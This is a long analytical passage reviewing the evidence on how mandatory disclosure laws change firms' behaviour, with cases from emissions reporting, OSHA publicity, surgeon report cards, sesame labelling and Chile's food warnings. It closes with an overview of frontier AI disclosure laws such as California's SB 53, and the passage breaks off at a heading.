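Food companies began removing trans fat before they had to label it, which suggests they were guessing how shoppers would react. California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, seems to have had a similar effect. The warnings now appear on a huge range of products, but *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* (Brett 2024), a law professor's review of disclosure laws, finds that they have done little to inform the public or change its behaviour. Companies reformulated many products anyway, and Brett thinks some may have feared a public reaction that rarely came.

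But private parties can also sue businesses that fail to warn, and they often do. So a company would have had a good reason to remove a listed chemical even if it expected customers to ignore the warning.

The greenhouse gas figures allow a test of expected demand without those lawsuits, and the result counts against it. Companies knew from 2009 that the EPA would publish their emissions, but Tomar found no significant reduction before publication in January 2012. The later reduction was no larger in industries that sell more to the public, or in states where more people believe that humans are changing the climate. The theory was less likely to hold here, since few people know which cement works supplied the concrete in their house. Expected demand remains a reasonable explanation for trans fat, but it is difficult to prove for any product because researchers usually have to infer managers'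 expectations from their actions.

### Seeing the total for the first time

Before the Toxics Release Inventory, a company's air and water permits used different measures, so even a manager with all the paperwork could not easily calculate the company's total toxic releases. Brett notes that some companies, such as Monsanto, promised dramatic cuts soon after the law passed, and that a major reason seems to have been the effect within the companies of compiling the figures. On this account, companies change because their managers see the total, and publishing it matters little.

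To test this, researchers need a period when firms measure their pollution but the public can't see the results. The greenhouse gas programme happened to create one. Sites began measuring in January 2010, and for two years only the companies and the EPA had the figures.

Tomar also needed to know what the sites had emitted before 2010, when most were not keeping track. He estimated this from their carbon monoxide emissions, which the EPA already had data on, because a given fuel burned under the same conditions produces carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide in fairly constant proportions. The method is rough, and when he checked it against real figures, it explained 42 percent of the variation between sites.

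He then compared the American sites with Canadian ones. Relative to the Canadian sites, emissions at the American sites did not change significantly during the two years of private measurement, and fell by about 11 percent after publication. The 95 percent confidence interval for the private period runs from a 3 percent fall to an 11 percent rise, so measurement alone might have reduced emissions, but probably not by much.

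The result may not apply to toxic chemicals. Most industrial carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel, and managers already knew what they spent on fuel. Managers who had never counted their toxic releases had more to learn from adding them up.

For greenhouse gases, though, it suggests that a programme that collected the same data but kept it private would lose most of its effect on emissions. In November 2025, Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law objected that a federal proposal to reconsider the existing programme treated public release of the data as incidental.

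### Comparison with rivals

The manager of a cement works may know roughly how much cement a nearby competitor produces, but not how much fuel it burns. The EPA's figures often go down to individual boilers and furnaces, so the manager can work out whether the competitor uses less fuel per tonne. Tomar calls this benchmarking and argues that it explains much of the fall in emissions.

His main estimate covers 2010 to 2013 and uses Canadian sites as the comparison group, because large Canadian emitters had been publishing their figures since 2004. In simplified form, the model is:

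ln(emissions) = site effect + industry-by-year effect + β(US × after publication) + controls

The site effect removes permanent differences between plants, and the industry-by-year effect removes anything that hit a whole industry in both countries, such as a slump in demand for steel. The difference-in-differences estimate, β, was −0.082, or a fall of 7.9 percent (e^−0.082 − 1).

The controls include regional gas prices, because American gas production had been growing since 2005 and a plant that switched from oil to gas would have cut its emissions with or without a disclosure law. The cuts were concentrated in industries that are hard to move, such as cement and glass, so companies do not seem to have lowered their figures by moving production abroad. Emissions per unit of output also fell by about 7 percent, although that estimate is no longer statistically significant when Tomar includes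 all his controls.

After publication, the gap between high and low emitters in the same industry narrowed by 20 to 31 percent. That fits benchmarking, but it could also happen if the dirtiest plants were catching up for other reasons. To separate the two explanations, Tomar used the delay in publication. During 2012, managers could see their rivals' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. If inefficient plants were catching up anyway, the 2011 figures should have better predicted which plants would cut most in 2012. But only the 2010 figures predicted the cuts. Managers seem to have reacted to how their plants compared in the published data.

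Tomar also identified companies that regularly looked up other firms' financial filings. Their sites cut emissions by 7.4 percentage points more than other sites did. The data behind this result match companies correctly only about 60 percent of the time. In a smaller, more accurate dataset, the difference was similar in size but not statistically significant.

The evidence that plants copied particular methods from each other is weaker, because the average overlap between a plant's processes and its rivals' barely changed. Canada is also an imperfect comparison, since Canadian plants made up only a tenth of the sample and each emitted about twice as much as an American plant. But the timing test compares American plants only with one another, so differences between the countries cannot explain its result.

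Firms that study their rivals may not learn what lawmakers intended. Tomar cites research by Fetter and colleagues on fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. When companies had to disclose their chemicals, they shifted to mixtures closer to those of more productive competitors. They learned from the disclosures how to get more gas out of a well, which may or may not make the well safer.

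### Professional pride

A bad score can hurt people even when it doesn't lose them money. This effect is hard to study because a bad score usually threatens both a person's income and their self-respect, and either could explain why they improve.

Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, found a way to separate financial motives from intrinsic ones among heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, where the state published report cards on their patients' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. His method relies on surgeons and the market sometimes learning different things from the same report card. Suppose two surgeons receive equally poor scores, and neither score will affect how many patients they get. The first already knew he was below average, but the second believed she was among the best. Neither has a financial reason to change, so if only the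 second improves, the likely reason is that she learned something unwelcome about her own work.

Kolstad estimated how much the report cards changed demand for each surgeon, and compared how surgeons responded to that incentive with how they responded to information that was new to them and unrelated to demand. The response to the new information was four times as large.

Surgeon report cards provide unusually direct evidence that disclosure can improve quality even if customers never react. We can't fully separate the effect of surgeons' private standards from that of their wish to look competent to colleagues, who can also read the report cards. The evidence also comes from an occupation where one identifiable person does the work and has trained for many years to do it well. A refinery's emissions depend on many engineers, managers and past investments, and no individual is named beside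 the total.

### Fear of exposure

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) singles out a few of the worst firms, whereas most disclosure laws make figures public for every firm. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the rest. The releases described each violation and went to local newspapers and the trade press.

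*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff to measure the effect of OSHA's press releases. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Comparing outcomes just above and just below a cutoff, called a regression discontinuity design, comes close to a randomized experiment as long as nobody can choose which side they fall on. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoffs, so employers had no reason to bargain for a fine just below one.

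Johnson focused mainly on the neighbours of the companies named in the releases. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 km. The effect shrank with distance, to about 36 percent within 10 km and about 30 percent within 50 km, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Serious accidents also became less common, so employers probably hadn't just become better at hiding violations.

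The effect is large even compared with an inspection. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites research finding that a typical inspection reduced later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent. A press release also reaches many workplaces at once, and Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one release. That estimate depends heavily on his method, since his 2017 draft put it at 40 or more. Either number would save a lot of work for an agency that, with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1 percent of workplaces a year.

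Neighbouring employers improved only in areas where unions were strong, though this included workplaces that had no union of their own. Johnson's explanation is that workers use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and that they can do this more effectively where unions give them bargaining power. A manager who reads about a $70,000 fine nearby may also fear that his own plant is next, but this does not easily explain the difference, because inspectors can fine employers whether or not unions in the area are strong.

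The comparison between areas is less secure than the main result, because places with strong unions also differ from others in their politics and industries. Customers may matter too. An account from Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy mentions a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its safety violations. It also quotes Johnson, who works at Duke, as saying that company lawyers had told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

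Inspectors had already caught these employers breaking the law, so the study shows that publicity can strengthen enforcement. It is weaker evidence about a law that makes every firm publish a figure, because most of those figures are legal and unremarkable, and someone else has to notice the bad ones.

### Pressure from neighbours and politicians

Households usually can't choose who supplies their tap water, so a water company with poor results won't lose customers to a competitor. This makes drinking water a useful test of whether disclosure works when buyers have no alternative.

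Under a 1996 federal law, American water suppliers must give their customers an annual report on contaminants. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compared these two groups before and after the rule, using data on 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. It found that the mailing requirement reduced violations of water standards by 30 to 44 percent, and violations that could affect health by 40 to 57 percent.

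The suppliers already knew about their own water, and Tomar points out that the reports spread information that was already available elsewhere. The remaining explanation is the reaction of the people who received the report, or a manager's fear of that reaction. According to Brett, a 2011 EPA review found that the public considered the reports "confusing, misleading, and alarming". But a supplier may not need its customers to understand a table of contaminants. A manager who has to send a letter admitting a violation to every home in town, including the mayor's, has a strong reason to avoid the violation.

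Large and small suppliers could have diverged for other reasons, such as differences in access to money for new treatment plants. The study also can't show whether suppliers responded to complaints or acted to prevent them.

With fracking, local people play a more direct role. At different times, several American states began requiring operators to disclose the chemicals in their fracking fluid. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, used the staggered dates to compare rivers and streams near wells before and after disclosure. They looked for salts characteristic of fracking waste, so they did not have to rely on the operators' own reports. Water quality improved significantly after disclosure, mostly because operators polluted less per unit of gas or oil produced and partly because they drilled less. Operators also used fewer toxic chemicals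 and had fewer spills.

The researchers attribute the improvement in water quality to public pressure, which disclosure made easier to apply. Measured water quality is much better evidence than reported releases, and this is one of the few results in which an independent measurement confirms that a disclosure law reduced pollution. The explanation is less certain than the improvement, because states that adopted disclosure rules were often reconsidering their other fracking rules at the same time.

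Politicians can put pressure on firms without passing a law. In the greenhouse gas study, emissions fell by about 5 percent more at sites in states whose senators had voted for climate legislation. Sites with sympathetic members of the House of Representatives showed no such difference. Changes in senators' voting records had little effect on emissions before the figures were published, but they did have an effect afterwards. Tomar infers that companies were trying to head off future laws. If so, they were being rather cautious, because the prospects for a national carbon price had already faded by the time the figures came out.

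### Does the law do the work?

Brett draws a stronger conclusion from the same field. She argues that disclosure might work through persuasion, markets or law, but that only law, which can compel a firm to change, has a good record. In her view, the public rarely reacts to new information, share prices recover quickly after bad news, and cutting pollution usually costs a firm more than either reaction would.

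Disclosures can lead to other pressure on firms even when few people read them. Published figures can give officials a reason to contact a company and ask for more than the law requires. Under Proposition 65, California officials have informally pressed businesses to stop using listed chemicals instead of just warning about them. Disclosure laws can also provide a basis for stricter ones, and later state and federal rules on toxic chemicals have reused the Proposition 65 list. Disclosures can supply evidence for lawsuits, and for objections when a company needs official permission. Community groups, for example, have used banks' lending statistics to challenge proposed mergers.

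A disclosure requirement can also be so burdensome that people change their plans to avoid it. Brett's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major projects. If an agency's short initial assessment finds significant harm, the agency must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which typically costs millions of dollars and takes years. Agencies therefore often modify a project until they can say that it will do no significant harm. A Toxics Release Inventory report costs a factory only about $1,100, so the factory would gain little by avoiding it.

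Some of the evidence on toxic releases fits her argument well. Refineries and circuit-board makers cut their releases most where states had set reduction goals, and ordinary air-pollution rules account for much of the fall. Proposition 65 also seems to have worked more through lawsuits than through consumer choice, though nobody has run a comparison that would show how much reformulation the lawsuits caused.

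But her two best examples are not simple disclosure laws. Brett acknowledges that the environmental policy act differs from the others because the burden grows with the harm an agency reports. That makes it closer to a penalty. If the laws that work are the ones with penalties attached, they are evidence that penalties work, which few people doubted. She also doubts some of the legal connections she lists, writing that disclosure has generally produced little new litigation and that weak disclosure laws do not usually lead to stronger ones.

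She is also too harsh on the toxics inventory. She concludes that it had no lasting effect on environmental performance and that most of the reductions existed only on paper. The best-known audit found the second claim to be true of waste totals but not of releases.

Brett's claim that persuasion does not work is the hardest to reconcile with the studies above. The water standards in Massachusetts already bound both large and small suppliers before the reports began, but only the large suppliers had to post the results to their customers. Brett accepts the reports as a relative success and attributes it to decisions inside the suppliers, perhaps from fear of a public outcry, which is not a legal mechanism. Pennsylvania's surgeons reacted to information that did not affect demand for their services, and no regulator had set them a target. OSHA's press releases did not increase the fines, and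 the neighbouring workplaces that improved had not been fined.

In most of these cases, disclosure was accompanied by legal rules or the prospect of them. OSHA needed a safety rule to enforce and an inspector to find the violation before it could embarrass an employer. Water suppliers reported their results against legal limits, so customers could see what counted as a failure. The greenhouse gas programme set no limits, but its effect was larger where legislation seemed more likely. The evidence supports a weaker form of Brett's argument, that disclosure often works better alongside rules or the threat of them because they give outsiders a standard to judge by and firms something to fear. It does not support her view that the other routes fail without the law.

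### A duty to plan

Some laws require firms to do more than report a number. After the toxics inventory began, 14 American states passed laws that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing them. The laws did not prescribe a method or a level of reduction, so a factory could promise very little in its plan and still comply.

Lori Bennear, who also co-wrote the drinking-water study, evaluated state planning laws in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using inventory data from about 31,000 plants to compare changes in states with and without them. Plants that had to plan cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others and were more likely to change their production methods to create less pollution. The effect faded after about six years.

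All these plants had to report to the inventory, whether or not their state required a plan, so the 30 percent is the effect of requiring plans in addition to disclosure, not the effect of disclosure itself. An environmental manager can fill in a form about last year's releases without talking to anyone who runs the production line. To write a plan, someone has to go through the process step by step and look for places where the plant wastes chemicals. The plans may have mainly uncovered cheap improvements that nobody had looked for, which would explain why the benefit ran out once plants had made them.

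The states that passed these laws may have been stricter with polluters in other ways. Firms also reported the outcome themselves, and the data have the same weaknesses as all inventory data. But the study suggests that forcing a firm to think about a harm can achieve something that publishing the total does not.

### Which routes have good evidence

It is easier to show that publication changed firms' behaviour than to show why. Johnson's study gives the most convincing evidence that behaviour changed, because an arbitrary cutoff decided which cases became public. The drinking-water and greenhouse gas studies are also good evidence, provided the groups they compare would have followed similar trends without publication. The fracking study depends on a similar assumption but has the advantage of independent measurements.

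The evidence is strongest for professional pride, because Kolstad designed his study to separate it from profit. Comparison with rivals comes next, because Tomar's timing test rules out the most obvious alternative. The evidence is weaker for the role of unions in workplace safety and of senators in greenhouse gas emissions, because it relies on non-random differences between places. In the drinking-water study, local pressure is inferred from the absence of other explanations.

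Expected demand, the explanation that Weil and colleagues favoured, has the least direct support. The greenhouse gas study found no sign of it, and in the cases where it seems most plausible, such as trans fat and Proposition 65, companies also faced lawsuits. The only close test of measurement alone found little or no effect. Lawsuits and stricter rules clearly change what firms do, but the evidence on how often disclosure laws lead to them comes mostly from case histories.

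## When does mandatory disclosure leave firms unchanged or make things worse?

Many disclosure laws have had little visible effect on firms, and a few have given firms a reason to do harm. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) found several hundred statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois that require disclosure, reviewed the research on whether such disclosures work, and concluded that they chronically fail. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) argued that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

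They mostly have in mind a person facing an unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. For disclosure to help, legislators have to pick the right facts, the firm has to present them properly, and the person has to find, understand, remember and use them. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, counts nine steps in their account. If each step independently worked 80 percent of the time, the sequence would work about 13 percent of the time (0.8⁹).

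People also face too many disclosures to read them all. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015), a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, repeats their count of 49 disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage signing. Even Richard Posner, a federal judge, said of his own home loan papers, "I didn't read, I just signed."

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure does harm. Mandatory disclosures compete for attention with more useful information, so a patient who has just sat through several legal notices may take in less about how to manage a chronic illness. Compliance costs about the same for small and large firms, which puts small ones at a disadvantage. Some states, for example, require vocational schools to publish statistics on as many as twenty topics. Disclosure can also weaken other legal protections. A court may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term that a firm hid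 from its customer, but a firm that disclosed the term in the required form can answer that it hid nothing. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law may also feel that they have dealt with the problem.

### Better choices or better products

Craswell says he agrees with about 85 percent of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, but he objects that they never say what would count as success. Some disclosures have what he calls a static purpose, which is to help buyers choose among the products already on sale. Others have a dynamic purpose, which is to make sellers improve those products, and a law can succeed at this even if it fails to help buyers choose, or the reverse.

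He lets s be the true level of some quality and r the level buyers perceive. Buyers need r = s to choose well, but to reward improvement properly they only need ∂r/∂s = 1, which means the perceived level rises by one point whenever the true level does. Suppose diners think a kitchen scoring 90 deserves a 70 and one scoring 80 deserves a 60. They are wrong about both kitchens, but an owner who improves from 80 to 90 still gets credit for all ten points.

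A disclosure law can also succeed in part. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study in which only 22 percent of patients could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread from the label. That is a poor result for a law meant to teach people about nutrition, but it is little evidence of whether bakers changed their bread. A baker might care a good deal about losing some of the customers who can use the label.

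Craswell's best example of a producer response is the decline in tar and nicotine in American cigarettes. Magazines published the levels for each brand from about 1950 to 1954, and manufacturers advertised them from 1958 to 1960. Between those periods, and again from 1960 to 1963, smokers had little access to the figures. Tar and nicotine typically fell when the figures were available and stopped falling when they were not. Public concern about smoking grew throughout, so it can't easily explain a decline that kept stopping and starting. Even this success was limited, because a cigarette with less tar is still dangerous.

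Craswell's example of salad dressing is less convincing. Makers of low-fat dressings had long advertised their fat content, but high-fat dressings lost market share much faster from 1994, when all makers had to publish it. Craswell calls this a dynamic effect, but it is a consumer response that could have happened without any maker changing a recipe.

Bubb adds that a disclosure can influence people without informing them, as a graphic picture on a cigarette packet does. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, the business-law scholar Eric Orts points out that having to report can prompt a firm to examine itself. Neither effect depends on consumers studying the facts and deciding carefully.

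Ben-Shahar and Schneider make a strong case against expecting disclosure to produce well-informed consumers, but their case about producers is much weaker. They acknowledge that disclosure might make firms behave more efficiently and that rating systems have had "moderate successes", but they discuss both only briefly. According to Craswell, one success they accept is the Los Angeles restaurant grades, but later research overturned the grades' supposed effect on illness. The better evidence against disclosure comes from cases where firms responded, but in the wrong way.

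### Turning away the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, so that hospitals would not look bad for taking difficult cases.

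But a surgeon can see differences between patients that a database doesn't record. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 diabetics who look equally ill in the database. Eighty have mild diabetes and a 2 percent risk of dying, while twenty have severe diabetes and a 10 percent risk. On average, 3.6 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon stops accepting the severe cases, the death rate drops from 3.6 to 2 percent, although nobody has received better care.

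Early studies found large improvements in New York, but they looked only at people who had bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) also followed elderly heart-attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons can decline to perform a bypass, which is usually planned in advance, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. Tracking heart-attack patients therefore shows what happened to everyone who might have needed surgery, including those whom surgeons turned away.

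The researchers measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were about 4 to 5 percent less ill, relative to those in other states. Heart-attack patients in the two states had not become healthier, so surgeons were most likely choosing easier cases. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons reported that they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

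More heart-attack patients had bypass surgery after the report cards, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones. Sicker patients, those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, did worse. The share who returned with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of 9.4 percent, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, compared with a usual rate of 5.5 percent. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among them, but another did not.

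The report cards had some benefits. Very ill heart-attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped for them, and healthier patients did slightly better. But hospital spending rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end within four years of New York's first report card, so they could have missed slower improvements. Kolstad found that some surgeons in Pennsylvania improved out of professional pride, but a surgeon can become more skilled and also more selective about patients.

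Death is about as clear an outcome as a law could require anyone to report, and the states had adjusted the figures with some care. But the people being evaluated could influence which patients were included in the figures.

A good score can also attract customers a firm would rather avoid. According to Craswell, the US Federal Trade Commission considered scoring lenders in the 1980s on how harshly their contracts treated borrowers who fell behind. It expected lenient lenders to attract the people most likely to default, so lenders would not compete for good scores. It banned the worst practices instead. Nobody tried the scores, so this remains a prediction, but hospitals that attract the sickest patients face a similar problem.

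### Adding sesame to bread

The FASTER Act has required American food companies to label sesame as a major allergen since 1 January 2023. Some bakeries responded by adding sesame to bread that had never contained it.

Companies added sesame because the rules on contamination are easier to meet when it is an ingredient. If it is not, a company has to take steps to keep stray seeds out, and it risks a recall if some get in. CSPI's *Have a food allergy?* explains that those steps are no longer necessary once sesame is on the ingredient list. A bakery that makes sesame buns and plain buns on the same equipment can either clean the equipment thoroughly between batches or add a little sesame to the plain buns and list it on the label.

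In a Michigan Public report (2023), Eric Dell, head of the American Bakers Association, said that sesame seeds are small and light and get into places that are hard to clean. He said a "may contain sesame" warning did not solve the problem because the FDA typically expects a recall for traces of an allergen even when the packet carries that warning. Some bakers decided that adding sesame was the only way to comply.

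CSPI lists five companies and brands that publicly admitted adding sesame, including Chick-fil-A, Olive Garden and Dave's Killer Bread, and says that many more products began listing it without explanation. The practice is legal. *New label law has unintended effect* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) quotes Naomi Seiler, who consults for an allergy charity and has a daughter with a sesame allergy, as saying that companies "are intentionally adding the allergen to food." The labels on these products are accurate, so someone who reads them can avoid the sesame. But people with the allergy have fewer foods to choose from, and someone who has bought the same loaf for years may not think to check it again.

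Nobody has published a count of how many products gained sesame and how many became safer. FDA (2023) reported that a number of manufacturers had set aside sesame-free buildings or equipment. CSPI unsuccessfully petitioned the FDA to stop companies from adding sesame to avoid such measures, but even its president, Lurie, wrote in *FDA misses opportunity to prevent food manufacturers from adding sesame* that most responsible manufacturers had cleaned up their production.

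The trouble came from combining the label with a strict rule on traces and letting companies escape that rule by declaring the hazard. A company that only had to list its ingredients would have had no reason to add one.

### Warning about everything

California's Proposition 65 also lets a business protect itself by declaring a hazard, because a missing warning can lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary one carries no penalty. A company that isn't sure whether its product needs a warning can print one instead of paying for tests and perhaps defending the results in court.

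When many companies choose the warning, products with very different risks carry nearly the same words. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe this "crying wolf" problem with medicines, whose users become numb to long lists of warnings. It also affects producers, because a company whose rivals all carry the same warning loses few customers by carrying it and gains few by making a safer product.

Yet the same law also led companies to reformulate many products, as Brett reports. Both responses can occur because a company can warn, remove the chemical, or stay silent and risk a lawsuit, and the cheapest choice depends on the product. A warning at the entrance to a car park probably drives nobody away, but a cancer warning on baby food could ruin the brand. The choice also depends on whether the chemical has a cheap substitute. This explanation is plausible, but without a count of the products in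 each group, nobody can say whether the law has produced more reformulation or more useless warnings.

### When nobody checks

Most disclosure laws rely on firms to report honestly about themselves. American food manufacturers work out the figures on their own nutrition labels, and in a 1994 sample, 48 percent of products had inaccurate figures for vitamin A and C content. The compulsory labels were new that year, so some manufacturers may still have been learning to prepare them. Vitamin content is also harder to state accurately than most nutrients, because it varies between crops and falls in storage. But an error rate this high suggests that few companies expected anyone to test their food.

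Weak checks on disclosed figures can remove a firm's reason to improve. A manufacturer that spends money on a better recipe gains no advantage over a rival that falsely prints a better number. The figures in the Toxics Release Inventory are also weakly checked.

Medical errors are even harder to check. According to Fung and colleagues, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. The report recommended that hospitals disclose serious errors to the public. By 2004, the state laws that required this had not worked. Few people are present when an error happens, and sometimes even the doctor doesn't notice it. Deciding whether a patient died because of a mistake or in spite of good care can take a long investigation. A hospital that looks hard for its own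 mistakes may also publish worse figures than one that doesn't.

A disclosure law can still work when disclosures are poorly checked. Trans fat levels in Americans' blood fell by more than half, so the reductions manufacturers printed on their labels must have been largely real.

### Calories on menus and warnings in Chile

New York City's calorie-posting rule shows how much the form of a disclosure may matter. The city made restaurant chains with 15 or more branches post each item's calories on their menus. A study that Bubb cites found that the posting reduced the calories in an average Starbucks purchase by 6 percent. Customers' knowledge of how many calories their food contained did not improve significantly, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when they explained their choices.

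That is a consumer response, and there is much less evidence of a producer response. The meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues, which covered menu labels but drew on few studies, found no significant change in products' calories. Calories are hard to remove, and a café that cuts a muffin from 420 calories to 400 gains little, since few customers would notice the difference.

Chile required warning labels on foods whose sugar or calorie concentration exceeds a set limit. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that manufacturers reformulated many products and that an unusual number ended up just below the limits, a pattern economists call bunching.

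A simple model shows why a threshold has this effect. Let c be a product's sugar content, T the threshold, and B the profit the manufacturer gains by avoiding the warning. Suppose that removing sugar becomes harder the more the manufacturer removes, so that getting down to the threshold costs k(c − T)². The manufacturer will reformulate if the cost is less than the gain:

k(c − T)² < B, or c < T + √(B/k)

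Suppose products with more than 10 g of sugar per 100 g must carry a warning. Avoiding the warning is worth $90,000 per product, and removing x grams of sugar per 100 g costs $10,000 × x². Manufacturers will therefore reformulate products that are up to 3 g over the limit, because removing 3 g costs $90,000.

| Product | Sugar before | Cost of avoiding the warning | Sugar after |
|---|---|---|---|
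| A | 8 g | $0 | 8 g |
| B | 11 g | $10,000 | 10 g |
| C | 12 g | $40,000 | 10 g |
| D | 15 g | $250,000 | 15 g |

Products B and C end up at the threshold, leaving no products just above it. The maker of A has no reason to improve its product, which already avoids the warning. Nor does the maker of D, the most sugary product, have a reason to improve it only partly, because a version with 13 g would carry the same warning. American companies responded to the rounding rule for trans fat in much the same way.

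If sugar is easier to replace, with k at $2,500, manufacturers will remove up to 6 g, and even product D drops to 10 g at a cost of $62,500. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, found that bunching in Chile varied a lot between types of food, as one would expect if some recipes are cheaper to change than others.

Barahona, Otero and colleagues estimate that Chileans' sugar intake fell by 9 percent and their calorie intake by 6 percent. Their 2024 draft, *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies*, attributes this to both healthier choices by consumers and new recipes. Shoppers mostly switched to a similar product without a warning, and they reacted more when they learned something new from the warning, especially about foods they had wrongly thought were healthy.

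Labels prompt few manufacturers to change their products if the threshold is too strict for most to reach or so lenient that most already meet it. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* estimates that the labels made consumers better off by the equivalent of 1.8 percent of their total spending, partly because of how firms responded. With the best possible thresholds, labels would benefit consumers about as much as a sugar tax.

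Some of the difference in results between Chile's warnings and the American calorie counts may come from the food they cover, rather than from Chile's use of thresholds instead of plain numbers. Chile's warnings cover packaged food, while the American counts cover restaurant meals, and a manufacturer may find it easier to cut the sugar in a yoghurt than a café does to cut the calories in a muffin.

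### What favours a producer response

Five conditions recur in the cases where firms made real improvements. The law concerned a measurable harm and produced figures that people could compare across firms. Firms could afford to fix the problem, the audience for the figures had some power over the firms, and someone could check whether the figures were accurate. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

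The condition that firms can afford a fix has the most consistent evidence, because researchers can compare products under the same law. In Chile, bunching varied between types of food. In the United States, trans fat was easier to replace in chips than in cookies. Researchers did not vary the cost of reformulation in an experiment in either country, but different public attitudes to the label can't easily explain why some foods changed more than others. The sesame and Proposition 65 cases suggest that removing the hazard must be not only affordable but also cheaper than declaring it.

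There is fairly good evidence that disclosure changes firms more when its audience has power over them. Publicity improved workplace safety more where unions were strong, and cut greenhouse gas emissions more where senators favoured climate laws, although these comparisons are only suggestive. The Pennsylvania surgeons showed that an outside audience isn't always necessary.

The best evidence that comparable figures matter is Tomar's finding that managers responded to their rivals' emissions only after they could see the figures. This shows that comparison can change what firms do, but not every disclosure law needs it. OSHA's press releases worked by describing one employer's violations, without ranking employers.

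The view that disclosure works better when the harm is measurable rests mostly on interpreting a few cases. Disclosure failed for medical errors, which are hard to measure, but it also had several other problems there. The closest thing to a test is the finding by Bae and colleagues that health risks fell in states that analysed the toxics data but changed little in states that only passed on the raw figures. The heart surgery report cards show that even when a harm is measurable, the figure can mislead if firms can choose which cases to include.

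There is the least direct evidence for the effect of accuracy checks. None of the studies compares strict and lax checking under the same disclosure law, and trans fat fell even though manufacturers supplied their own figures. Independent checks have been most useful for finding out whether a law worked. Without the independent observers in King County, for example, officials might have mistaken better scores for cleaner kitchens.

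All five conditions come from about a dozen well-known laws whose results were already public. With so few cases, a different list of conditions might fit just as well. A fair test would be to use the conditions to predict a new law's effects before anyone knows them.

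## What do the laws require frontier AI developers to disclose?

California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier AI developers, and the European Union has similar rules. Some of these requirements have not yet taken effect.

| Law | In force from |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
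| California AB 2013, on training data | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 (safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028) |

In December 2026, SB 53 is therefore the only one of the three state safety laws in force. The other two largely copy it.

### Trust but verify

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. He then convened a group of experts to work out a policy for these models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) set out the group's advice, an approach they called "trust but verify".

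Developers know far more about their models than any government does, which is a reason to rely on their expertise. But companies in other industries have hidden what they knew. The report cites tobacco companies, which publicly denied the dangers of smoking that their own research had found, and oil companies, which made good private forecasts of global warming. So outsiders need ways to check what developers tell them.

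The report found that the public knew too little about where developers get their data, how they keep models safe and secure, how they test them, and what happens after release. It argued that publishing more would make developers more accountable, help them compete on safety, and give people better grounds for trusting them. In the terms used for the older laws, these benefits involve responses from both producers and consumers. The report listed public information as one of three main ways to increase transparency, along with whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations.

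The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeat this list but leave out third-party evaluations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of the bill required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to allow time for the small number of AI auditors to grow. The final law does not require audits.

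### Who must comply with SB 53

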